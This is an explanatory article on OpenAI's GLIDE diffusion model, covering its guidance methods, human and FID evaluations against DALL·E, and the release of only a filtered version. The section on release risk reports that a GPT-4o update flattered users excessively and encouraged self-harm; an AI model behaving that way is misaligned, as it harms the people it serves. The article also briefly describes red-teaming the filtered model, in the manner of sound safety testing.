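# OpenAI's GLIDE: a text-to-image diffusion model and the decision to withhold its full version

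## How GLIDE turned a caption into an image

GLIDE is a text-to-image model that generates a picture from a written caption. It can also repaint part of an existing picture to match a caption. OpenAI presented the model in a December 2021 paper. The name stands for Guided Language to Image Diffusion for Generation and Editing. GLIDE builds directly on a study of diffusion models that two of the paper's eight authors, Alex Nichol and Prafulla Dhariwal, had published earlier that year. A third author, Aditya Ramesh, was the lead author of the paper on DALL·E, OpenAI's first text-to-image model.

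Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues' *GLIDE* (2021) describes a system with about five billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. A base model with 3.5 billion parameters composes a small picture, and a second model with 1.5 billion enlarges it. OpenAI never released this full model, citing concerns about disinformation and deepfakes. It published a far smaller version trained on filtered images, then adapted the design for DALL·E 2, its next image generator.

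### DALL·E and CLIP

DALL·E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, generated a picture much as a language model generates a sentence. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) first trained a compression network to turn a 256×256 colour image into a 32×32 grid of codes, each with one of 8,192 values. They then put the caption, cut into at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), in front of the 1,024 image codes. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, learned to predict this sequence one item at a time. It had 12 billion parameters and learned from 250 million image-text pairs from the internet. To generate an image, DALL·E predicted each code from the caption and the codes before it, and a decoder then converted the completed grid into pixels.

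The compression made the problem small enough for a transformer but lost detail. Even when the network only compressed and restored a real photograph, the texture of a cat's fur or the lettering on a shop front could be distorted. The quality of DALL·E's published pictures also depended on selection. For each caption, Ramesh and colleagues normally generated 512 candidates and kept the ones that another OpenAI model, CLIP, scored highest, which is called CLIP reranking.

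CLIP measures how well an image and a caption match, but it does not generate images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. A training batch of N pairs allows N² combinations of an image with a caption, of which only N are real pairs. Training raises the similarity of the two embeddings in the real pairs and lowers it in the other N² − N. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion combinations. After training, CLIP can score a caption that appears nowhere in its training data, which a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot do.

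### Diffusion

GLIDE is a diffusion model. It makes an image without a grid of codes, by starting from random noise and removing predicted noise step by step, across all the pixels at once. The idea dates from 2015, but Ho, Jain and Abbeel showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) that it could produce high-quality pictures, and GLIDE uses their training method with small changes.

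Training needs a supply of damaged images, and the damage follows a fixed rule. At each step the procedure shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, that is, random numbers from a bell curve. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, after which practically nothing of the original remains. There is no need to run through the steps in turn, because many small doses of Gaussian noise add up to one large dose. If x₀ is the clean image and ε a fresh draw of noise, the image at step t is

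xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ is a number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The network receives xₜ and the step number t, and its task is to predict ε. Writing ε̂(xₜ, t) for the prediction, the loss that training minimises is the average squared error

L = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

over random images, random steps and random noise.

Suppose one pixel has a clean value of 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1, the random noise drawn for it is −0.5, and the step is one where √ᾱₜ = 0.8 and √(1 − ᾱₜ) = 0.6. The noisy value is then 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. If the network predicts −0.4 for the noise, its squared error on this pixel is 0.01. The predicted noise also implies an estimate of the clean image, which for this pixel is (0.34 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.725.

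The plain squared error simplifies a loss derived from probability theory, which gives different weights to different noise levels. Ho and colleagues dropped those weights, which makes training emphasize the heavily noised images. They measured the effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when a set of generated images is more like a set of real ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the simplified loss lowered the FID from 13.51 to 3.17.

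Generating a new image means running the process backwards. The sampler starts with an image of pure noise, asks the network for the noise in it, subtracts a fraction of that prediction, adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise and repeats:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) + σₜ · z

Here αₜ is the share of the signal's variance that survives a single step, z is the fresh noise and σₜ sets its amount. Each step has to add only a little noise so that a bell curve is a good approximation of the possible results of undoing it. The network then needs to supply only the curve's centre and width. The possible results of removing all the noise in one step would have no such simple form. GLIDE's network learns the width as well as the noise, which lets the sampler produce good pictures in fewer steps.

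### From the caption to 256×256 pixels

GLIDE first splits a caption, such as the paper's "a corgi wearing a bow tie and a birthday hat", into tokens. It then passes them through a text encoder, a transformer with 24 layers and about 1.2 billion parameters. The encoder returns one vector for each token, which also reflects the surrounding tokens.

The image network, with about 2.3 billion parameters, is based on the one in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021). It is a U-Net, whose layers reduce the image to coarser and coarser grids and then build it up again, with direct connections between layers that work at the same resolution. The earlier version converted a label from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, such as "malamute", into a single vector that rescaled and shifted the activity inside each block of the network. Nichol and colleagues added the text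 in two ways. The last token's vector replaces the label's and affects the whole network. The vectors of all the tokens also go into every attention layer; these layers determine which other information is relevant to each part of the image, so the area becoming the dog's head can draw on "birthday hat".

The base model works at only 64×64 pixels, a sixteenth of the pixels in the final picture, so settling the composition takes comparatively little computation. The upsampler, also a diffusion model, then produces the 256×256 version. It starts from noise at the higher resolution and receives the small picture, stretched to the new size, as additional input at every step. It also receives the caption through its own, smaller text encoder.

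Nichol and colleagues trained both models on the same data as DALL·E. The base model trained for 2.5 million updates of 2,048 examples each. That is about 5.1 billion examples, or roughly twenty passes through a dataset of 250 million. Training took roughly as much computation as DALL·E's, although the base model had less than a third as many parameters.

For the pictures in the paper, the base model took 150 steps and the upsampler took 27. The upsampler's steps were spread unevenly over the original thousand, with ten in the final fifth, where little noise remains, and two in the noisiest fifth. The team found this schedule by trying alternatives and comparing their FID. One image took 15 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip. A generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading kind of image generator before diffusion, needs a single pass.

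### Guidance

A diffusion model given a caption can still produce an image that fits it poorly, because it samples from the whole range of images that its training makes plausible for those words. GANs have a setting that trades variety for better individual images, and Dhariwal and Nichol wanted the same for diffusion. Simple approaches, such as adding less noise during sampling, only produced blurry images. Guidance worked better, by adding a push towards the label or caption at every step. The guidance scale, s, sets the strength of the push.

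Their own method, classifier guidance, needs a second network that recognises what an image shows. Given a half-finished image xₜ and a target label y, the classifier returns a probability for y. Its gradient gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels would raise that probability fastest. The sampler moves the centre of its next step in that direction:

shifted mean = mean + s × variance × gradient of log p(y | xₜ)

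In effect, this multiplies the diffusion model's probability for an image by the classifier's probability raised to the power s. Suppose the diffusion model gives two images equal probability and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The better match becomes 1.5 times as likely as the other when s = 1 and about 3.4 times as likely when s = 3. The images become less varied as s grows because weaker matches become rarer.

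Captions are a poor fit for this method because no classifier has a list of all possible captions. CLIP guidance gets round the difficulty by using CLIP's score in place of the classifier's probability. With f(xₜ) for the image embedding and g(c) for the embedding of caption c, the rule becomes

shifted mean = mean + s × variance × gradient of (f(xₜ) · g(c))

where the dot product is large when picture and caption fit. Most of the images that the sampler passes to CLIP are still full of noise, however, and the public CLIP models had trained on clean ones. Hobbyists had already made those models work for guidance, at the price of various additional tricks. Nichol and colleagues instead trained new CLIP models on noisy 64×64 images, and found that these gave pictures of equal or better quality with a simpler procedure.

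Classifier-free guidance needs no second network at all. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, whose method had appeared in a workshop paper in 2021, run the diffusion model twice at each step, once with the label and once without. They then exaggerate the difference. In GLIDE a caption replaces the label, and the rule is

guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional)

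where each term is a prediction of the noise. Suppose that for one pixel the network predicts 0.20 without the caption and 0.30 with it. The caption accounts for a difference of 0.10. At s = 3 the guided prediction is 0.20 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.50, which lies well beyond both originals. The sampler subtracts predicted noise, so it moves this pixel further down than the caption alone would have moved it. With s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary captioned prediction, 0.30, and there is no guidance. (Ho and Salimans write the rule with a weight w, where s = 1 + w, so their w = 2 is the same setting.)

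The method is justified by Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a caption given an image is proportional to p(image | caption) / p(image). A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a factor, the negative gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. Subtracting the prediction made without the caption from the one made with it therefore gives the gradient of an implicit classifier, without training one. Ho and Salimans point out that this holds exactly only for perfect predictions. The difference between two real networks' outputs is in general not the gradient of any classifier, and they saw no prior reason to expect a good guidance signal from it, so the case for the method rests on its results. They wanted to remove the classifier because following a classifier's gradient is also how one constructs an image that fools it, so a guided picture might score well without being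 any better. The same concern applies to CLIP guidance, and human evaluators did prefer GLIDE's classifier-free pictures to its CLIP-guided ones.

The network must be trained to make predictions without a caption. After the main training, Nichol and colleagues continued training the base model in the same way but replaced 20% of the captions with an empty sequence. On those examples the network receives only the noisy image, so it learns what pictures look like in general. The other 80% preserve its ability to follow text. The same weights then produce both predictions, and the only extra computation at generation time is a second run of the network at each step, so 150 steps take 300 runs.

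Classifier-free guidance is still the standard method in image generators. In *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models*, Sergievskii, Turevich and Kastryulin (2026) tested eight proposed refinements on two recent open models and found none that consistently beat it. Most generators that predict image codes one after another, as DALL·E did, now use it too, according to *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* by Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026). Some fast models, including SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell, avoid the second run because they are trained to reproduce the guided result in a single run, as *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes.

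### Inpainting

GLIDE often failed to render long captions with many objects in one attempt, so Nichol and colleagues also let users build a scene in stages. In inpainting, the user erases part of a picture and supplies a caption, and the model fills the gap. One example begins with "a cozy living room", and further captions add a painting of a corgi above the couch, a round coffee table and a vase of flowers on the table.

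An ordinary diffusion model can fill in a missing region of a picture without additional training. After every sampling step, the sampler pastes the known part of the picture back in, with the amount of noise that matches that step. But early in the process, when the model is forming the broad layout of the missing region, the surroundings are almost as noisy as the gap, so it has little to match the new content to. In the team's early experiments, this sometimes left visible edges.

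They therefore trained GLIDE for the task. They erased random regions of training images and gave the network a noise-free copy of what remained, alongside the usual noisy image. This required four more input channels, three for the red, green and blue values of the remaining picture and one for a mask marking the erased area. The weights on the new channels started at zero, so the network initially behaved as before and gradually learned to use the added information. Because the model had the clean surroundings from the first denoising step, it could match their lighting and style, including shadows and reflections. The upsampler received the complete small picture and the unerased part of the large one.

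As a side effect of the new training, the model sometimes filled the gap with something that suited the surroundings but had nothing to do with the caption, as happened with a request for a golden necklace. When Nichol and colleagues withheld the clean surroundings and went back to pasting, GLIDE followed captions more consistently, but the new objects did not always fit the scene as smoothly.

### Three versions

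The name GLIDE covers three models of different size and training data.

| Version | Parameters | Training data | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.5 billion, plus a 1.5-billion-parameter upsampler | DALL·E's data, about 250 million image-text pairs | No |
| GLIDE (small) | 300 million | Same as the full model | No |
| GLIDE (filtered) | 300 million | About 67 million pairs that remained after filtering | Yes |

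GLIDE (small) was an experimental control. It was trained on the same data as the full model, so comparing the two shows what the additional parameters contributed. It has the same size and training settings as GLIDE (filtered), so differences between those two come from the data, though not from the filters alone. OpenAI built the filtered set from a separate collection of several hundred million images, which overlapped little with DALL·E's dataset, and ended with roughly a quarter as many pairs as DALL·E's had.

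## What the tests showed, and how GLIDE compared with DALL·E

The evidence that GLIDE improved on DALL·E comes mainly from people who chose between pairs of images. Nichol and colleagues showed evaluators two 256×256 images and asked which looked more photorealistic or, in a separate test, which better matched a caption. Evaluators could also answer that neither was clearly better, which counted as half a win for each side. The team collected 1,000 choices for each comparison of photorealism or caption similarity, except that it collected only 500 for caption comparisons when searching for the best guidance scale.

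### Elo and FID

Where more than two versions competed, the team converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If version i has the score σᵢ and version j has σⱼ, the expected share of choices that i wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((σⱼ − σᵢ)/400))

and the published scores are those that make the evaluators' actual choices most probable. (The appendix to the paper prints the two scores the other way round, which would give the loser the higher rating and must be a slip.) Only the gap between two scores has a meaning. A gap of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the choices, and one of 200 points to 76%. Scores from separate experiments are not comparable: the full model, at the same guidance scale, scored 82.7 for photorealism in one experiment and 133.0 in another, against different opponents.

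FID needs no human judges and compares whole sets of images. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of features. Two statistics then summarise a set: the average of the lists, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With μ₁ and Σ₁ for the real images and μ₂ and Σ₂ for the generated ones,

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

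The first term grows when the average generated picture differs from the average real one. The second grows when the generated pictures vary more or less than the real ones, or in different ways. The standard test at the time used MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. Nichol and colleagues generated pictures for 30,000 of its validation captions and compared them with all the validation photographs.

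### Classifier-free guidance or CLIP guidance

The team first had to choose between its two ways of pushing an image towards the caption. It searched for the scale that evaluators liked best for each method, then compared the winners with each other and with unguided sampling, on COCO captions. These are the Elo scores:

| Method | Photorealism | Caption similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −88.6 | −106.2 |
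| CLIP guidance, scale 2.0 | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free guidance, scale 3.0 | 82.7 | 110.9 |

Classifier-free guidance leads CLIP guidance by 155.9 Elo points on photorealism, so it should win about 2.45 comparisons for each one it loses (10^(155.9/400)), or 71% of them. Its lead of 81.6 points on matching captions corresponds to a 62% win rate. CLIP guidance made pictures match their captions better than no guidance did (135.5 points, or 69%), but it hardly made them more realistic (15.4 points, or 52%).

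CLIP guidance could raise an automatic measure, the CLIP score, much further than classifier-free guidance could. The score averages the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each picture and its caption. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples, images that score higher by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring model without being any better. Ho and Salimans had seen the same danger in guidance by a classifier. The guiding and scoring models were different networks, since the guide had trained on noisy images and the scorer was a smaller public version of CLIP. But they shared a training objective and some of their data, so they may well have had weaknesses in common, as the hypothesis requires. The human test shows that the CLIP score ranked the methods wrongly, but it doesn't establish the cause. Some of the higher score was genuine, given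 that CLIP guidance improved on unguided pictures.

Later evidence fits the suspicion. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani, Togashi and colleagues tested LAFITE, a GAN whose training directly rewarded agreement with CLIP. Its pictures had an average CLIP score of 0.82, against 0.76 for real photographs with their own captions, but people rated the match between picture and caption at 3.73 out of 5 for LAFITE and 4.78 for the photographs. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, also scored higher than the photographs, at 0.78, although nobody had optimised it for the score. A very high CLIP score therefore does not prove that a model has exploited CLIP, but it is also poor evidence of a good picture.

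### GLIDE against DALL·E

Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE with DALL·E under three conditions, each with DALL·E at two temperatures. At a temperature of 1.0, DALL·E picks image codes with the probabilities it predicts, and at 0.85 it picks the more likely codes more often than that. The table shows GLIDE's share of the wins.

| Condition | DALL·E's temperature | Photorealism | Caption similarity |
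|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 1.0 | 91% | 83% |
| No reranking | 0.85 | 84% | 80% |
| DALL·E with CLIP reranking | 1.0 | 89% | 71% |
| DALL·E with CLIP reranking | 0.85 | 87% | 69% |
| DALL·E with CLIP reranking, GLIDE blurred | 1.0 | 72% | 63% |
| DALL·E with CLIP reranking, GLIDE blurred | 0.85 | 66% | 61% |

Without reranking, the test compares unselected pictures from the two models. Reranking gives DALL·E many attempts per caption, while GLIDE still gets one. Each DALL·E sample printed in the paper was the best of 256. At a temperature of 0.85, reranking cut GLIDE's share on captions from 80% to 69%. It didn't help DALL·E on realism, where GLIDE's share went from 84% to 87%, a change small enough to be chance. This is as expected, because CLIP, which does the reranking, scores how well a picture fits the caption, not how real it looks. The paper's introduction gives the reranked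 figures, 87% and 69%.

DALL·E's image compression blurs its pictures, so an evaluator might prefer GLIDE simply because it is sharper. To test this, in the last condition the team put GLIDE's finished pictures through the same compression network, so that they lost detail in the same way. GLIDE's share on photorealism fell from 87% to 66%. Its lead over an even split shrank from 37 points to 16, so more than half of it depended on sharpness. Its share on caption match fell from 69% to 61%, perhaps because objects are harder to recognise in a blurred picture. At a temperature of 1.0, the photorealism lead shrank by a little less than half, from 39 points to 22.

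An FID result in DALL·E's own paper also supports this. When Ramesh and colleagues slightly blurred both the real photographs and the pictures from every model, DALL·E's FID became the best by about 6 points. Sharpness is a real merit, so GLIDE's advantage on the unblurred pictures still counts. The blurred condition shows that GLIDE also composed somewhat better pictures, but by a much smaller margin than one would infer from 87%.

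GLIDE achieved this with a smaller network than DALL·E's and about the same amount of training computation. It also had a better FID on COCO, 12.24 compared with about 28 for DALL·E. Neither model had trained on COCO's captions. When the team removed the 21% of validation photographs that resembled GLIDE's training images, its FID rose only to 12.89, and the smaller reference set could explain most of that increase.

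GLIDE's lead over DALL·E on FID is more certain than the size of that lead, because reported scores for DALL·E vary. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Google's Imagen model, lists DALL·E at 17.89. Gafni, Polyak and colleagues (2022), in *Make-A-Scene*, trained their own 4-billion-parameter copy of DALL·E at Meta and measured 34.60. GLIDE's score of 12.24 is better than both.

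That figure also comes from a guidance scale of 1.5, where FID was best, whereas evaluators preferred 3.0. Guidance reduces variety, and FID penalises a set of images that varies less than real photographs do. Evaluators saw one picture from each model, so they could not notice the missing variety, which FID measures at least in part.

FID has not proved a good substitute for human judgement, though. According to *SDXL* (2023), people clearly preferred the pictures of SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, to those of two earlier versions, although SDXL had the worst FID of the three. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) found a correlation of −0.900 between rankings of models by FID and by human raters on 100 COCO captions, so people usually preferred the model with the worse FID. For GLIDE and DALL·E, FID and the human raters agree, and the human choices deserve more weight.

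### Size, guidance and the released model

The team used GLIDE (small) to test whether the large model had been worth training. Without guidance, the full model, which has more than ten times as many parameters, scored 108 Elo points higher than the small one on photorealism and 109 higher on captions. Guidance made a bigger difference than size, raising the small model's score by 160 points on photorealism and 207 on captions. By the Elo formula, the small model with guidance should beat the full model without it in about 57% of comparisons on photorealism and 64% on captions.

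When both models used guidance, the full model still beat the smaller one by 105 points on photorealism and 70 on matching the caption, equivalent to being chosen 65% and 60% of the time. The two 300-million-parameter models often gave an attribute to the wrong object and did worse on captions that specify an arrangement, such as a stack of coloured blocks. Of the two, GLIDE (small) handled unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator, much better than GLIDE (filtered).

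OpenAI ran no such human evaluation on the released GLIDE (filtered). Many of the company's usual test captions call for people, and it had removed pictures of people from that model's training data. Otani and colleagues did test the model, using 1,000 COCO captions and asking three annotators to rate each picture from 1 to 5. GLIDE (filtered) scored 2.56 for fidelity, or how much the image looked like a real photograph, behind Stable Diffusion's 3.09 but ahead of two other models. It came last of the four for alignment with the caption, scoring 2.96 against Stable Diffusion's 4.35. Its alignment score rose to 3.41 on DrawBench, a set of 200 deliberately difficult prompts. The lack of people in its training data may explain why it did worse on ordinary scenes than on hard ones. Its FID was 39.80, far worse than the full model's 12.24, so tests of the public model are a poor guide to how well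 the withheld one performs.

### How far to trust the comparison

OpenAI built both GLIDE and DALL·E and chose the evaluators, captions and settings, which is a bigger concern than chance. With 1,000 independent choices, the standard error of these percentages is between 1 and 1.6 points, so even GLIDE's narrowest win, 61%, is far from an even split. Otani and colleagues found that chance could change the ranking of four models when samples were small, and they recommended samples of more than 500, which GLIDE's tests had.

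A bigger gap is that Nichol and colleagues do not report who the evaluators were, how many took part or how often they agreed. This was normal at the time. Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 text-to-image papers, including GLIDE's, and found that only 20 included any human evaluation. Of those, four disclosed how many ratings each sample received, and none reported agreement between raters.

Such details can change results considerably. In a pilot study, Otani and colleagues had crowdworkers recruited under different entry requirements rate the same Stable Diffusion pictures and real photographs. Workers with a good approval record gave the generated pictures 3.81 for fidelity, about one point below the photographs. Workers with the platform's "Master" qualification gave them 2.65, almost two points below. Replacing general rating labels with specific ones, such as whether an image looked AI-generated,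 raised the workers' agreement on fidelity from 0.18 to 0.39 on Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

Better models have not made realism easier to rate. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026), six trained annotators scored pictures from three recent models on a five-point scale. Agreement was again only 0.39, and on 62.2% of the images the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. When the annotators instead painted over the areas that looked wrong, agreement rose to 0.82.

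Both studies concern scores for single images, whereas GLIDE's evaluators had the easier task of choosing between two. Paired choices tend to be more consistent, but they only show that one model beats another, so a high percentage may reflect a good model or a weak opponent. For example, earlier in 2021 Ramesh and colleagues had reported that DALL·E beat DF-GAN, an older model, 90% of the time on realism and 93% on matching captions, by majority vote of five people. Eldesokey and colleagues add that a paired choice does not reveal which feature of the image decided it, though GLIDE's blurred condition partly addresses this for sharpness.

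Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the comparison, because the company had released neither full model. The closest outside test came from Google, where Saharia and colleagues compared Imagen with GLIDE using pictures that OpenAI supplied. For each DrawBench prompt, raters saw eight random pictures from each model, with 25 raters for each of the 11 categories. Imagen, the newer model, won in 8 categories on caption alignment and in 10 on image quality, but it did not beat GLIDE on caption alignment in the other three. Google had an interest in the result, which is not direct evidence about DALL·E.

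The same paper gives a reason to doubt COCO captions as a test of language understanding. Saharia and colleagues trained two versions of their model with different text encoders. The versions performed similarly on COCO, but on the harder DrawBench prompts, raters preferred one of them for caption alignment in all 11 categories. The evidence for GLIDE is therefore strongest for realistic pictures of familiar scenes and weaker for difficult instructions.

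### Failures and speed

Everyday captions would seldom reveal GLIDE's known failures. It could not produce a cat with eight legs, a car with triangular wheels, a bicycle with continuous tracks in place of wheels or a mouse hunting a lion. Gafni and colleagues attribute such failures to strong associations in the training data, where cats have four legs and wheels are round. Their own model works around the problem by accepting a rough sketch along with the text. It had no sketch category for a mouse or a lion, so they drew the mouse as an elephant and the lion as a cat, and relied on the caption to specify the intended animals.

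Automatic scorers may miss the same kind of error. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) tests them on pairs of images in which one matches the caption and the other looks more typical but does not match it.

GLIDE's other weakness was speed. Without optimisation, it took 15 seconds to generate an image, too slow for real-time use. For the evaluations, the team raised the base model's sampling steps from 150 to 250, which slowed it further but slightly improved its FID. GLIDE was still faster than DALL·E, which also had to generate many candidates per caption to get its best results.

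## Why OpenAI withheld the full model and released a filtered one

In December 2021 OpenAI published the code and weights of GLIDE (filtered), along with a CLIP model also trained on filtered images. It has never published the weights of the full model. In a short section on safety, Nichol and colleagues argue that releasing the full model without safeguards would greatly reduce the skill needed to make convincing disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or videos, usually of real people).

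### Staged release, hosted access and a weaker model

OpenAI had held back a model before. When it announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It then published the model in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, an approach called staged release. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, the time between versions lets the developer analyse risks and benefits as the models grow.

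During the delay, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University ran a survey in which people gave text from the largest GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and text from the next largest 6.72. OpenAI cited this small difference in November 2019 as a reason to publish the largest version. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although another partner had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda.

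With hosted access, by contrast, the model stays on the developer's servers, and users send in prompts and receive the results. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that the developer can revoke a user's access, but that outside researchers can do little beyond trying inputs and looking at outputs. OpenAI chose hosted access for DALL·E 2.

A developer can also combine the two. In 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened it to more users through a hosted service, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote, describes this sequence.

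OpenAI published a single, weaker version of GLIDE, set no schedule for a stronger one and offered the public no hosted service for using the full model. It had released GPT-2 in stages, temporarily withholding the full model while it collected evidence that could support releasing it. GLIDE had no later release that such evidence could inform.

### The argument

The case for the decision needs four premises:

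1. The full model would let unskilled people make convincing fakes.
2. OpenAI could not recall the weights after publishing them.
3. A small model trained without pictures of people would lack most of that ability.
4. The small model would still be useful for research.

Nichol and colleagues openly state the claims about fakes and research. They nearly state the claim about the small model when they say they removed images of people from the training data to limit many harmful uses. They don't mention that weights cannot be recalled, which is what makes publishing weights riskier than opening a website. They also don't state the judgement that the harm avoided outweighs the loss to researchers who would have liked the full model.

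### Convincing fakes

Even an unskilled user of the full model could use inpainting to put a white hat on a man in a photograph, and evaluators found the model's pictures more realistic than DALL·E's. These findings are the evidence that the model was dangerous, but they do not measure how dangerous it was. The team did not ask untrained people to make fakes with both GLIDE and ordinary photo-editing software, or check whether viewers mistook the results for photographs. Its evaluators only compared generated pictures with each other. GLIDE also had no equivalent of the GPT-2 survey, in which people were at least asked how credible they found the output.

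A sceptic could add that photo editors had made convincing fakes for decades, and that GLIDE's pictures were small, at 256×256 pixels, or about a thirtieth of the pixels in a full-HD video frame.

In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argue that older methods of faking images, such as photo editors, took a lot of time, skill or pictures of the victim, while text-to-image models need little of any of these, and that inpainting makes it especially easy to alter a real photograph. They were writing about stronger models than GLIDE. They also think public debate worries too much about disinformation and too little about sexual images made without consent, and cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic. The premise is therefore plausible, but nobody knew how large the effect would be, and the worst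 harm might have been to private individuals more than to politics.

### Weights that nobody can recall

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two later OpenAI models to illustrate the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, which it hosted, after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people download more than three million times a month, because copies already on other people's computers would keep working.

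Released weights cannot be recalled, but this is a weaker reason to withhold the full model than it seems. Withholding them did not keep the method secret, because Nichol and colleagues published the architecture, the training settings and the guidance method. OpenAI had conceded in its last GPT-2 announcement that determined people could replicate a language model without its release. The same premise is an equally good argument for hosted access, which would have let outsiders test the full model under supervision, but the paper does not discuss that option. GLIDE (filtered) cannot be recalled either, so a great deal depended on its filter.

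### How the filter worked

The team labelled several thousand random images from its unfiltered collection by whether they showed a person. It shrank each image so that the shorter side was 224 pixels, then took three crops, one from each end of the longer side and one from the middle. CLIP's image encoder turned each crop into a list of features, and the team averaged the three lists.

A support-vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, then separated the images with people from those without. The team moved the boundary until the classifier missed fewer than 1% of the images with people, which also discarded more images without people. An early version had missed some people in poor light or partly hidden. The team fixed the cases it had noticed by switching to a CLIP model that processes images in finer detail.

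To find violent images, the team used CLIP to search the collection for words such as "weapon", trained a similar classifier on a few hundred examples, and improved it by repeatedly labelling the images closest to its decision boundary. The same kind of search found hardly any hate symbols, so the team used a search engine to collect pictures of two, the swastika and the Confederate flag, and trained a classifier on those. About 67 million image-text pairs remained after all the filtering.

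To check the people filter, the team ran it on another 1,024 images, looked through the ones it had passed as free of people, and found nobody in them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a share p of the images that pass actually show people, the chance of seeing none of them among n images is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 1,024, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0029. At 95% confidence, the check therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3%, or some 200,000 of the 67 million images. This limit assumes that all 1,024 images passed the filter. If only half did, it rises to almost 0.6%, or about 390,000 images. The real number may have been far lower, but the batch was too small to show that.

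### Red-teaming and added risk

What the model could draw matters more than how many images the filter missed. Nichol and colleagues tested this by red-teaming GLIDE (filtered), which means deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. None of their adversarial prompts produced a recognisable picture of a human, but they do not report how many they tried.

OpenAI also tested what could happen if someone combined the filtered model with other software. Used with a public CLIP guidance program, whose CLIP model was trained on unfiltered images, the filtered model produced some face-like shapes and some hateful imagery. But when the same CLIP model guided a diffusion model that was already public, the images were about as good and often more recognisable. OpenAI ran a similar test on the CLIP model it was releasing. On the prompts it tried, that model did not noticeably improve violent images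 or images of people compared with existing public CLIP models.

These tests measure added risk, often called marginal risk, which is how much more harm people could do with the release than with the tools they already had. Tse and colleagues recommend the same comparison, since a model that only duplicates cheap, available tools adds little danger. They add that small increases in risk can accumulate across releases, and that a developer should assess what a capable outsider could get from the weights by modifying them. OpenAI red-teamed the released model only in its published form. The company also did not apply the comparison to the full model, which would have meant comparing GLIDE's fakes with those made in a photo editor.

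The team also acknowledged that GLIDE (filtered) could still do inpainting, and called for more research into how people might misuse this ability. Removing people does more to prevent deepfakes than to prevent disinformation, because a misleading picture doesn't need a person in it. For example, one of the paper's edits with the full model adds "a fire in the background".

### Remaining biases and the cost to research

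GLIDE (filtered) still produced stereotyped images, even though images of people had been removed from its training data. It generated more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys". For "a religious place", it tended to draw church-like buildings, and classifier-free guidance strengthened this tendency. The filtering was also biased, since the hate-symbol classifier was trained on two symbols prominent in America and probably left others in the data. GLIDE (filtered) also drew harmless symbols, including an orange triangle and a recycling symbol, less faithfully than GLIDE (small) did, which Nichol and colleagues attributed to the filtered model's smaller dataset.

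OpenAI acknowledged that filtering left the model with less knowledge of the world, especially of anything involving people, and made it worse than GLIDE (small) at combining objects. The company did not recommend it for commercial use.

The filtered model was still useful for research. Anyone could study its guidance and inpainting or train it further, and Otani and colleagues included it in their study of human ratings. But researchers could not use it to test how well the full model faked images of people, so they could not check the claim behind OpenAI's decision to withhold that model. Solaiman lists outside auditing among the main considerations in any release, and releasing a deliberately harmless model does little to make such auditing possible.

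### What happened next

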